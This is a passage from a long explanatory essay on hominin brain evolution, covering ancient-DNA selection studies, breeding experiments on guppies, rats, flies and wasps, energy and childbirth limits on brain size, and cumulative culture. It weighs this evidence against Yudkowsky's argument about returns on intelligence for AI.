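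| *Homo ergaster* | swings between 750 and over 1,000 g | usually towards the low end of this range |
| *Homo habilis* | swings between 400 and almost 1,000 g | skulls of about 500 to 800 cm³ |

The model reaches the right final size in each case because the researchers chose its settings to produce that size. Only the path for *Homo sapiens* fits the fossils well. The model is therefore poor evidence about exactly when selection changed. But it shows that brains can keep growing for a very long time after a single change in conditions, without pressure that keeps rising. No single set of conditions produced all the species, however. Later species generally needed a larger share of challenges from nature, and the three with the largest brains needed returns on learning that diminished more slowly.

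### Traces of selection in DNA

The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) that human genes have changed much faster in the past 40,000 years than before. They searched the DNA of living people for long stretches that many people share, a sign that a useful variant has recently spread and carried nearby DNA with it. They found so many recent cases that, if evolution had always gone at this rate, humans and chimpanzees would differ far more than they do. The hundredfold acceleration that Yudkowsky discusses comes from this paper.

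Hawks and colleagues attributed much of the acceleration to population growth, which increases the supply of mutations without strengthening selection. The acceleration also involved all kinds of traits, including resistance to disease, and brains shrank during the most recent part of it.

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence, because researchers can follow how common a variant was at different times. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East within the past 18,000 years. They found 479 places in the genome with more than a 99% probability of selection. The typical variant changed its carriers' fitness by a little under 1%.

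Selection on these variants was often far from constant. One variant greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies. Its frequency rose from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. It may have protected people from another disease until tuberculosis became common.

Akbari and colleagues also looked at combinations of many genetic variants that predict traits in people today. Some of these predictors shifted by about one standard deviation in the past 10,000 years, including the predictor of cognitive test performance, which increased. That is about 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, or 25 times the long-term rate for brain size. The rates are not strictly comparable, because a genetic predictor captures only part of the variation in a trait. If the shift is real, variants that help with today's tests became more common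 while brains were shrinking. But researchers identified these variants in industrialised societies, and Akbari and colleagues caution that the variants' effects on people in the past are unclear.

The main threat to such findings is population structure, meaning that different groups of ancestors carried different variants to begin with. If migrants to Europe had more of some variant than the people already living there, the variant would become more common in Europe as the groups mixed, without any selection. Akbari and colleagues tried to remove this effect by testing whether knowing when people lived helped predict their variants after accounting for genetic similarity. They checked 38 earlier claims of selection outside a group of immune genes that are especially hard to analyse. Only 18 held up, and they attribute most of the failures to population structure.

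Combining many variants makes the problem worse. If people with one ancestry do better on tests because they went to better schools, a genetic study may wrongly link thousands of markers of that ancestry to test performance. Each error is tiny, but together they can look like selection when people with that ancestry move into a region.

In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) reduced this risk by identifying variants in Europeans and testing for selection only in other populations. They used DNA from 7,244 people in five regions and examined 33 traits influenced by many genes. Few showed clear selection in one direction. Rheumatoid arthritis was one, probably because variants that raise its risk also help fight infections. When the researchers tested Europeans with variants identified in Europeans, several more traits appeared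 to have been under selection, but population structure may explain some of these results. However, their data could miss a lot of real selection, especially outside Europe.

*Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on 104 variants associated with dyslexia in the past 15,000 years. People have been reading for only about a third of that time, and until recently few could read, so this result is weak evidence about selection on intelligence in general.

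These studies show that the strength and even the direction of selection on a gene can change within a few thousand years. But 18,000 years is only about half a percent of the time since brains measured around 400 to 450 cm³, and nobody has comparable DNA from *Australopithecus* or early *Homo erectus*. The genetic evidence therefore can't show whether selection for intelligence rose while brains tripled in size.

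### When intelligence creates a need for more intelligence

Several theories predict that selection for intelligence strengthened as hominins became cleverer. Ben‐Dor and Barkai distinguish these from theories in which a single change, such as the invention of cooking, made larger brains worthwhile. They argue that two million years of brain growth can be explained by a problem that grew because hominins responded to it, but not by a problem of fixed size.

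Social competition is one such problem. Once hominins could cope with predators and find enough food, their most dangerous rivals were other hominins. A person clever enough to outwit everyone in one generation might be average some generations later. Runaway sexual selection could work similarly, since the standard for a clever mate would rise with the average.

In Ben-Dor and Barkai's own theory, early humans preferred to hunt large animals, which provide a lot of meat per kill. As hunters became more skilled, large animals became scarcer, and people had to catch smaller and faster ones. This took better tools and more planning, which let them deplete the remaining prey in turn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that culture may also have fed back on brain size.

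González-Forero and Gardner's model counts against social competition as the main driver, because arms races in the model did not produce stable human-sized brains. It can't be used to test sexual selection, since everyone in it is female and reproduces without a mate. Declining prey size fits the model's emphasis on challenges from nature, but it conflicts with the assumption that nature does not get harder as hominins improve. None of these theories has direct evidence of how much selection rose, or when.

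Even a moderate feedback of this kind would undermine the inference from steady progress to constant returns. Suppose that selection is proportional to the ability *C* that a species already has, so that doubling ability doubles the pressure for more. Suppose also that each doubling of ability halves the gain from a further unit of selection. With *k* and *a* as constants, the two effects cancel:

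**gain per year = (*k* × *C*) × (*a* / *C*) = *k* × *a***

Ability would then rise in a straight line even though returns were diminishing. Starting from zero, reaching twice the ability would take four times as much total selection, and reaching ten times the ability would take a hundred times as much. Anyone who assumed constant selection would wrongly conclude that returns were constant. If they were, the same feedback would make ability grow exponentially.

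Hominins may also have been selected for different abilities at different times, an idea behind the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's reply to the argument from evolution. How much selection could have hidden diminishing returns depends on the kind of feedback driving it. Contests between rivals can reward even a tiny lead, but if hominins were mainly trying to catch increasingly difficult prey, an improvement had to be large enough to bring home more food. That would leave less room for the gains in ability to have shrunk.

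## Breeding experiments that select for brain size or learning

Fossils show roughly how much hominin brains changed, but researchers have to guess how much selection it took. Breeders control the selection, so if they choose parents by the same rule and measure the offspring in every generation, diminishing returns should appear as shrinking gains. Experimenters have selected for brain size in fish and for learning in rats, flies and wasps.

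### Guppies bred for brain size

In 2011 the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues began breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. They started with three separate stocks of 75 pairs, descended from fish caught in a river in Trinidad. Nobody can weigh a living guppy's brain, so the researchers let each pair breed, then killed the parents and compared their brains with those expected for fish of that length. In each stock, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest relative brain size founded one line, and the offspring of the 15 with the smallest founded another. The researchers repeated the selection within each of the six lines in later generations.

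This is very strong selection. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The average of two parents varies less than individuals do, by a factor of √2, so the chosen parents were about one standard deviation above their generation's average. That is about 5,000 times the selection differential needed to produce the long-run growth of hominin brains.

The table shows the difference in relative brain size between the large-brained and small-brained lines. The first two figures come from Kotrschal and colleagues. The others come from *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* and *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which give different values for the fifth generation.

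| Generation | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 (some of the males) | 13.8% |
| 4 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 12.5% or 15.4% |

The gap widened quickly at first and then hardly at all. This is weak evidence that returns fell, because the figures come from different samples and the two estimates for the fifth generation differ by almost three points. The researchers also seem to have relaxed selection before the fifth generation, which they bred from 30 unrelated pairs in each line.

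The early speed is better established. If the large-brained and small-brained guppy lines moved equally far from their starting point, each changed by about 4.5% in two generations. Hominin brains took about 4,000 generations to grow by 4%. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Hominin brains may still have grown slowly because a larger brain usually reduced the number of offspring in some ways about as much as it increased it in others. The guppies can be used to examine both effects.

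### What the larger brains gained and cost

Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task, and *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained males were faster than small-brained ones to learn the way through a maze to a female. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the females' result showed better learning. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) rejects their objection. One reason for caution is that the large-brained fish also explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, which might help them in an unfamiliar tank even if they aren't better learners.

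Larger brains did not bring an advantage in every later test. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, 96 females from the seventh generation took a test in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict how they went about learning it. In a separate experiment, researchers selected for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. The lines differed by about 10% after five generations, but *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no effect on how the fish moved in groups.

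Even the successful tests can't show whether returns on brain size diminish. They compare two groups, and any two points fit a straight line as well as a flattening curve. The researchers also bred all the fish for either large or small brains, so a gap in learning could mean that larger brains improved it, that smaller brains impaired it, or both. A test of diminishing returns would need learning scores at several brain sizes, with unselected fish for comparison.

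To find out whether larger brains helped fish survive, Kotrschal and colleagues put 800 guppies, half of them from large-brained lines, into each of six artificial streams. Seven weeks later they added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained females. Large-brained males did no better than small-brained ones, with 38% surviving compared with 40%. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier to spot.

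The large-brained females may have survived by taking fewer risks. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator.

Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and their young grew more slowly. They also had a weaker innate immune response, the body's first defence against infection. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept fish alone in tanks with plenty of food and no predators until they died. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, 18% less than the 1,274 days for small-brained fish. (The paper's abstract gives 22%, but that is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.) The difference appeared in all three stocks, so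 it is unlikely to be an accident of breeding in one line.

How much these disadvantages matter depends on where the fish live. Few guppies in a river full of predators would live to 1,000 days, so they would lose few offspring by ageing faster and gain many by avoiding predators. In a safe pond, the disadvantages could outweigh the benefits. A brain with the same ability to learn would then spread in the river and disappear in the pond, so its fitness returns would differ while its cognitive returns stayed the same.

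It is unclear how far the drawbacks of bigger brains apply to other animals. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who was wary of generalizing beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

### Rats bred to run a maze

Researchers had already bred mammals for learning, though not for brain size. *The Inheritance of Behavior* (McClearn, 1962) recounts a first attempt, which the psychologist Edward Tolman reported in 1924. Tolman tested 82 rats in a maze, then bred the best learners with each other and the worst with each other. The offspring of the best learners did better than the offspring of the worst, but the gap shrank in the next generation. Tolman suspected that the maze was an unreliable test and that mating brothers with sisters had weakened the rats.

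Robert Tryon helped Tolman build a better maze that recorded errors automatically, then started again with a larger and more varied stock of rats. He ran 142 rats through the maze 19 times each and counted how often they entered dead ends (Tryon 1942, *Individual Differences*). A rat's errors on some trials predicted its errors on others almost perfectly. Tryon bred the rats that made few errors ("bright") with each other, and did the same with those that made many ("dull"). By the seventh generation, the worst bright rats did about as well as the best dull ones.

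After that the gap persisted but hardly grew, although Tryon kept selecting until about the twenty-first generation. This is the clearest slowdown in any of these experiments. Tryon thought that almost all the rats within each line had come to carry the same genetic variants for maze learning. Selection would then have almost no genetic variation left to act on, even if rats' brains could in principle become much better. The scoring may also have contributed to the slowdown, because a rat that makes almost no errors has little room to improve its score.

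The psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode later suggested that experimenters' expectations might produce such differences. They told students that some ordinary rats were bright and others dull, and the supposedly bright ones scored slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* points out that this effect was far smaller than the gap between Tryon's lines, and that Tryon's automatic maze gave handlers little chance to influence the scores.

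A more serious limitation is that the bright rats were not generally clever. In 1949 L. V. Searle gave both lines a battery of tests. The bright rats learned better when hungry and working for food, as in Tryon's maze, but the dull rats learned better when the reward was escape from water. Open spaces upset the bright rats, and some of the maze's mechanical parts upset the dull ones. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that about equal numbers of bright and dull rats chose the shortcut in an experiment designed to test whether rats form a mental map. Selection had improved performance in one kind of task, partly by changing motivation and temperament, and the dull rats' advantage in water suggests that some of the changes behind this gain made the bright rats worse at other tasks.

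The advantage could also depend on upbringing. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised rats from selectively bred bright and dull strains in different surroundings. Dull rats learned as well as bright ones when both were raised with plenty of objects to explore, and bright rats did as badly as dull ones when both were raised in restricted surroundings.

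Selection can also link unrelated traits. Descendants of Tryon's bright rats had higher activity of a certain brain enzyme, and researchers suspected that this helped them learn. McClearn describes two tests of this idea. In the second generation of a cross between the bright and dull lines, rats with more enzyme activity made more errors. Rats selected directly for high enzyme activity also learned worse. Tryon had only one bright line and one dull line, so a chance association could easily look like a cause. Kotrschal's three separate stocks make this mistake much less likely.

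Tryon also reports that the psychologist Mary Shirley weighed rats' brains and found no reliable relationship between brain weight and maze ability. If the same was true of Tryon's rats, selection improved their maze learning without relying on larger brains. That would fit Yudkowsky's view that wiring matters, though he has much broader skills in mind.

### Flies and wasps bred to learn

Insects breed quickly enough for longer experiments. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies sample two foods, one of them bitter. Hours later, the flies chose where to lay their eggs when neither food was bitter. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered the difference left more descendants. The populations had clearly improved by about generation 15 of the 51-generation experiment. According to *Directional selection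 failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, this method produced both faster learning and longer memory. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar foods, so it was not limited to remembering one flavour. It also had a drawback, because larvae from the improved populations competed less well when food was scarce.

Selection for learning does not always work. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025) reported another attempt with fruit flies, using a maze with odours. The flies' climbing changed, but their learning and memory did not. The founding flies may have had too little inherited variation in learning, or the maze may have measured learning too poorly for selection to act on it. The species as a whole is unlikely to lack such variation, because Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics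 of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that earlier experiments had demonstrated it.

The best-controlled of these insect experiments, reported in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection*, used a small parasitic wasp. Researchers trained females by letting them lay eggs in fly pupae on a yellow or blue background. A day later they put each female in a tube with one yellow end and one blue end, and bred only from those that went to the colour they had been trained on. They repeated this for ten generations in four lines, each paired with a control line whose parents they chose at random. Learning improved in all four selected lines, with no consistent change in the controls.

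Better learning seemed to do the wasps little harm. *What are the costs of learning?* reports no difference between selected and control wasps in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of offspring. But when selection stopped, learning gradually fell back towards its original level, and it fell less when selection was only weakened. Good learners must therefore have been leaving slightly fewer descendants, because of some disadvantage too small for the other measurements to detect.

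Even this design gives only a rough measure of returns, because the scores depend on how often wasps choose the right colour. Wasps that have learned nothing average 50%, and no score can exceed 100%, so measured gains must eventually shrink even if the wasps' underlying ability keeps rising at the same pace.

### From a few generations to a hundred thousand

All these experiments relied mainly on genetic variants that the founding animals already carried. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* links the guppies' change in relative brain size to the activity of a single gene. The paper cites the speed of the response and its similarity across the separate stocks as evidence that the relevant variants were present from the start.

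New mutations could hardly have contributed to the guppies' larger brains. About 60 fish founded each new generation of a line. At the human mutation rate, a given change to one DNA letter would arise in such a line about once in 2 million generations. Even if 10,000 different changes would each enlarge the brain, one of them would arise only about once in 200 generations, and it would probably then be lost by chance.

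Small populations also use up their existing variation sooner. By Robertson's rule, the total expected advance from existing variants is 2*N* times the gain in the first generation. That is 120 times the first gain for a line of 60 animals and 20,000 times for a population of 10,000. The rule assumes very weak selection, and the strong selection breeders use would reach a lower limit. We should therefore expect a plateau like Tryon's in a small laboratory stock, and it gives little reason to think that hominins ran into diminishing returns at the same point.

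Early success is also hard to extrapolate. The first few generations of selection mostly make useful variants that are already present more common, so they can produce gains even if better variants are extremely hard to find. Hominin brains grew for over 100,000 generations, long enough for new mutations to matter a lot. Fruit flies, at two weeks per generation, would need almost 4,000 years to match that. Lenski's bacteria have evolved long enough to depend on new mutations, and their gains did shrink, but bacteria have no brains, so the result may not apply to brain evolution.

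## Energy, childbirth and the limits on brain size

A brain can only be as large as the body can support. Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer young, and hominins must have given something up for their larger brains too. One reply to Yudkowsky is therefore that food and childbirth, rather than the difficulty of improving minds, determined how fast hominin brains grew and how large they became.

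### Where the energy came from

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. Other primates' brains use about 9%. *From fossils to mind* reports that the share exceeds 60% in young children, when the brain is forming connections fastest.

Herculano-Houzel found in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day, in large and small brains alike. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain therefore need 516 kcal a day, or about 25 watts. Since each additional billion neurons needs the same amount of energy, if the returns on brain size diminished, this was because the extra neurons were less useful or because the extra food was harder to get.

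According to *The Expensive Brain*, by Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik, an animal can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by taking in more energy overall or by using less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction.

The best-known proposal of the second kind is the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler published in 1995. The gut, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, and ours is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler argued that hominins who ate richer food could manage with a smaller gut and use the energy saved to support a larger brain.

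If this trade is a general rule, mammals with larger brains should have smaller guts. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested this by comparing brain and organ sizes in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. The study corrected for body mass without fat, since a fat animal weighs more without needing more brain or gut. It found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller guts, or with smaller hearts, lungs, kidneys, spleens or livers. Mammals with larger brains instead tended to have smaller fat reserves, as Potts (2011) points out in *Big brains explained*.

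Humans don't fit that pattern either, because we have large brains and a lot of fat. Hominins could still have traded gut for brain, as the guppies seem to have done, even if mammals in general do not. But according to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*, Navarrete and Isler favoured the idea that hominins saved energy over two million years by growing more slowly and by walking on two legs, which takes less effort than knuckle-walking or climbing.

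In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues showed that humans use energy faster than chimpanzees. The search for savings had made sense because the two species seemed to use it at the same rate, as Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* stated when Navarrete's study appeared. Pontzer's team gave people and apes water labelled with rare isotopes and tracked how fast the isotopes left the body, which shows how much energy it burns. The sample included 141 humans, 27 chimpanzees, 8 bonobos, 10 gorillas and 11 orangutans, according to the blog Simanaitis Says (2016). After correction for body size, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

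At 6 kcal per billion neurons, a human brain uses roughly 360 kcal a day more than a chimpanzee's. The extra 400 kcal would cover this, but it would leave little for the other differences between us and chimpanzees. We have children at shorter intervals, live longer and carry at least three times as much fat.

Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, found a larger difference by studying foragers. They divided each group's energy use by the amount expected for a mammal of the same size and body composition in the same climate. The ratio was 0.96 for chimpanzees, close to that of an ordinary mammal, and 1.42 for the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The chimpanzees used a lot of energy at rest but only half the expected amount on activity. The Hadza were well above average in both.

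These chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, where they had little reason to move. But even if wild chimpanzees are 50% more active, they would still use only about three-quarters of the expected amount of energy on activity. Yegian and colleagues think a mammal's energy use is limited partly by how fast it can shed heat, because every kilocalorie burned has to leave the body as heat. Humans sweat far more effectively than other primates, which may have raised that limit. If so, one of the changes that made large brains possible was unrelated to how brains work.

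### How many hours a hominin had to eat

Energy is a strict limit only if an animal can't gather more of it. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out how long hominins would have had to feed each day on the raw diet of living primates. For 11 primate species, they divided the energy that each should need by the hours it spends feeding. Larger species got more food per hour, but not in proportion to their size. The daily feeding time is then:

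**hours = (70 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*) / (25.4 × *M*^0.526)**

Here *M* is body mass in kilograms and *N* is the number of neurons in billions. The top line is the energy the body and brain need each day, and the bottom line is the energy gathered per hour. The table uses their neuron counts, with body masses of 60 kg for *Homo erectus* and 70 kg for *Homo sapiens*.

| Species | Body mass (kg) | Neurons (billions) | Body (kcal per day) | Brain (kcal per day) | Food (kcal per hour) | Hours of feeding |
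|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 38 | 35 | 1,071 | 208 | 172 | 7.4 |
| *Homo erectus* | 60 | 62 | 1,509 | 372 | 218 | 8.6 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 70 | 86 | 1,694 | 516 | 237 | 9.3 |
| Gorilla | 125 | 33 | 2,612 | 200 | 321 | 8.8 |

Gorillas feed for almost eight hours on an average day and close to ten on the worst days. Orangutans feed for about eight hours and lose weight when food is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that apes can't feed for more than about eight hours a day for long, so *Homo erectus* and later species could not have lived on an ape's diet.

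The model is too rough to set an exact limit. It overestimates the gorilla's feeding time by an hour, which is most of the difference in feeding time between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*. National Geographic adds that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to yield the same energy, and this alone might explain why their brains aren't larger.

The formula also shows that a large brain requires little extra food. A 70 kg person with the brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* would need to feed for 8.0 hours a day instead of 9.3, so the additional 51 billion neurons require 1.3 hours of feeding. An ape that already feeds for eight hours may be unable to add those 1.3 hours, but gathering 16% more food per hour, a modest improvement in diet, would make them unnecessary.

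Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think the improvement was cooking, an idea they take from the primatologist Richard Wrangham. Heat softens food, so it takes less time to chew and the body absorbs more of its energy. Cooking would also have freed hours for social life and other activities in which a better brain is useful.

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, disagree. They point out that the formula for food per hour comes from primates that eat mostly plants. They replaced it with a range of fixed rates and raised the body's energy needs by almost half to allow for activity. By their formula, a 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons needs 12 hours a day to get enough food at 250 kcal per hour, but 6 hours at 500. The paper gives 5 hours at the higher rate, which doesn't match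 its formula. They did not measure what early hominins actually gathered, so their calculation shows only that a better raw diet would have been enough. It also confirms that hominins with large brains needed better food than apes get.

The dates are a more serious problem for the cooking hypothesis. In Cornélio and colleagues' review, the oldest clear evidence that hominins controlled fire comes from hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, about 790,000 years old. Burned bones and plant ash from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa are about a million years old, but their link to human activity is unclear. Gingerich's first phase of brain growth had ended by then. His second phase began about 700,000 years ago, so cooking could have helped supply the energy for that one. Earlier hominins may also have cooked without leaving any evidence, because small campfires rarely leave traces that last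 a million years. Meat is the obvious alternative for the first phase, since it is rich in energy even when raw.

Cornélio and colleagues also fed mice raw or roasted beef for four days and found that the mice got no more energy from the roasted beef. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel cite an earlier study that found the opposite. Neither result settles how much early humans gained from cooking, especially from cooking roots and other tough plants.

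### Why birth might limit the brain

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright favours a compact pelvis, but large-brained babies need a wide birth canal. Washburn thought evolution had resolved this conflict by leaving more of the brain's growth until after birth, which would explain why human babies are so helpless. According to *The Obstetrical Dilemma* (Nelson, 2016), a newborn human's brain measures about 400 cm³, roughly a third of its adult size, while a newborn chimpanzee's is about 40% of its adult size.

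The birth canal therefore limits the size of a newborn's head, not an adult's. If newborns' brains stayed at 400 cm³ and then grew fourfold, adults' brains would reach 1,600 cm³, more than the average for Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Infants would, however, be helpless for longer. Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd have suggested that this helplessness drove the evolution of larger brains. In their account, helpless babies need clever parents, clever parents need large brains, and large brains require earlier births, which make babies even more helpless. In that case the limit at birth would have strengthened selection for intelligence. Nelson objects that the same model can lead a species towards small brains and long pregnancies, depending on where the species starts.

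Researchers have also questioned whether walking keeps the pelvis narrow. When we stand on one leg, as we do during each step, muscles at the side of the hip hold the pelvis level. In the standard mechanical model, these muscles have to work harder if the hips are further apart, so walking with a wider pelvis should take more energy. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues measured people walking and running and found that those with wider pelvises did not use more energy (*A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, 2015).

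Grunstra and colleagues defend the older view in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. They cite a reanalysis of Warrener's data in which energy use rose weakly with hip width in women. They also note that the volunteers were recreational runners, a group unlikely to include anyone whose pelvis makes running difficult. If evolution removed the least efficient pelvic shapes long ago, little variation would remain to detect.

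*Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?* (Stansfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest simulations, in which making the pelvis 20% wider raises the energy needed for walking by only about 1%. The hip muscles use more energy, but savings in other muscles offset most of the increase. Stansfield and colleagues suggest that if walking did limit the width of the pelvis, it did so by tiring the hip muscles rather than by raising the body's total energy use. Selection can act on very small disadvantages, so even 1% might matter over a million years, but it doesn't look like a barrier to a wider pelvis.

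A different conflict now has better support, between birth and the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that holds up the organs above it. A larger birth canal gives this muscle a wider gap to span, which raises the risk of incontinence and of organs slipping out of place, according to a summary of recent work by the Austrian research institute KLI. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) reconstructed two unusually complete Neanderthal pelves, one from a young woman and one from an infant. The parts that matter for birth were very similar in Neanderthal and modern women, while the parts that matter for walking differed. If walking had set the size of the canal, species with different hips should have had different canals. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the main conflict was between birth and the pelvic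 floor.

Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the timing of birth depends on energy instead. A fetus needs more energy as it grows, and in their account labour begins when the mother can't supply any more. Human pregnancies are not short compared with those of other apes. Nelson gives about 38 weeks for humans, 32 to 34 for chimpanzees and 37 for gorillas. *Humans as inverted bats* explains that this theory and the pelvic ones can both be right, because this one concerns what triggers birth and the others concern why the pelvis has not widened.

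A tight fit is not unique to humans either. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborn heads with the opening of the birth canal in 29 primate species. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but several monkeys and bushbabies had a tighter one. A newborn squirrel monkey's head is almost twice the size of the bony opening. It can pass through because the baby comes out face first and the mother's hip bones temporarily separate. Many squirrel monkey infants die, but selection has evidently produced ways to get a large head through a small gap.

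### Why some large heads don't disprove the limit

Yudkowsky accepts that difficult births could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. He doubts that difficult births kept heads at their present size, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than we do.

The cliff-edge model, which Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues published in 2016, weakens the first of these points. Larger newborns tend to survive better, so selection favours babies that are larger relative to the birth canal. This advantage grows gradually with size, then falls sharply once the baby is too large to fit, because both it and its mother may die.

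Suppose that each extra standard deviation of newborn size, relative to the birth canal, raises the number of surviving offspring by about 10%, and that every birth is fatal if the baby is too large to fit. The average size that leaves the most survivors is then 1.8 standard deviations below the largest size that fits. Because size varies, about 4% of babies are still too large. A baby one standard deviation above average fits without trouble, so the model predicts that there will be large-headed people whose mothers survived the birth. Selection still opposes any further increase in the average, because it would make more births fatal.

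The Neanderthals are better evidence for Yudkowsky. Both they and Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had larger brains on average than people today, and Neanderthal birth canals were about the same size as ours. So childbirth did not cap adult brain size at today's average, although it may have made each increase harder.

### What the limits imply about returns

If food or childbirth limited brain size, a plateau in size is poor evidence about the returns to better design, because selection could have kept improving the brain's wiring. An AI would not face these limits. The human brain runs on 25 watts because a forager had to find the food for it, whereas an AI's operators can buy more electricity and chips. Yudkowsky similarly notes that an AI could gain a lot by acquiring existing computers.

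However, this defence of good returns is weaker if childbirth did little to limit brain size. If brains could have grown but did not, larger brains must have stopped bringing enough extra offspring to outweigh their drawbacks. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened recently, but he can't tell whether extra tissue had stopped improving thought or better thought had stopped producing more children. The first would be evidence against good returns on hardware, while the second would be little evidence about an AI.

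These limits also make brain growth harder to interpret. Isler and van Schaik suggest in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if almost every primate would benefit from being cleverer, differences in their relative brain size may mostly reflect how well each species can avoid the drawbacks of a larger brain. A hominin that found richer food would then evolve a larger brain even if the benefit of intelligence had not changed and its brain's wiring had not improved. The pace of brain growth would reflect how quickly diets improved and would not support line 2 of Yudkowsky's argument.

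We can use the earlier model of brain size to estimate how much growth better food might have caused. Raising a forager's yield from the 237 kcal per hour in the table to the 500 that Cornélio and colleagues considered would cut the time needed to feed a brain of a given size by a factor of 2.1. If lost offspring fell in the same proportion, brains would grow 2.1-fold with logarithmic returns and about 4.5-fold with square-root returns. The actual growth was about threefold. Nobody knows how feeding time translated into offspring, so we can't tell from these figures which curve is right, but better food alone could have produced growth on this scale.

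Returns still matter even when food is easier to get. As in Yudkowsky's Jevons argument, selection would have favored using some of the extra energy for brains only if this improved fitness at least as much as using it elsewhere in the body. This puts a lower bound on the returns to larger brains, but not on the returns to better-designed ones.

The reason the limits loosened also matters. Sweating and efficient walking could have evolved without any increase in intelligence, and brain growth that followed from them would owe little to earlier cognitive gains. But if hominins got more food because they had become better at hunting, making tools or controlling fire, the extra food was itself a return on intelligence. Brain growth would then partly reflect the value of those earlier improvements, even though food was the immediate limit.

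## Experiments on social learning and the role of culture

Few people could work out how to make fire or hunt deer if nobody had shown them. These skills are part of cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. If humans dominate because they accumulate knowledge, individual minds improved less than that dominance suggests.

The exaggeration could be very large. Suppose a chimpanzee discovers one useful trick in its life and a human discovers two. The chimpanzee's trick dies with it, while each human passes on every trick they know to a successor. After 1,000 generations, the latest human knows 2,000 tricks and the latest chimpanzee knows one. The human is only twice as inventive but knows 2,000 times as many tricks, and the remaining factor of 1,000 comes from keeping what earlier generations found.

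The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly by citing European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people there ate. They apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe, grew weaker and died. Even with large brains and their lives at stake, they could not work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned over many generations.

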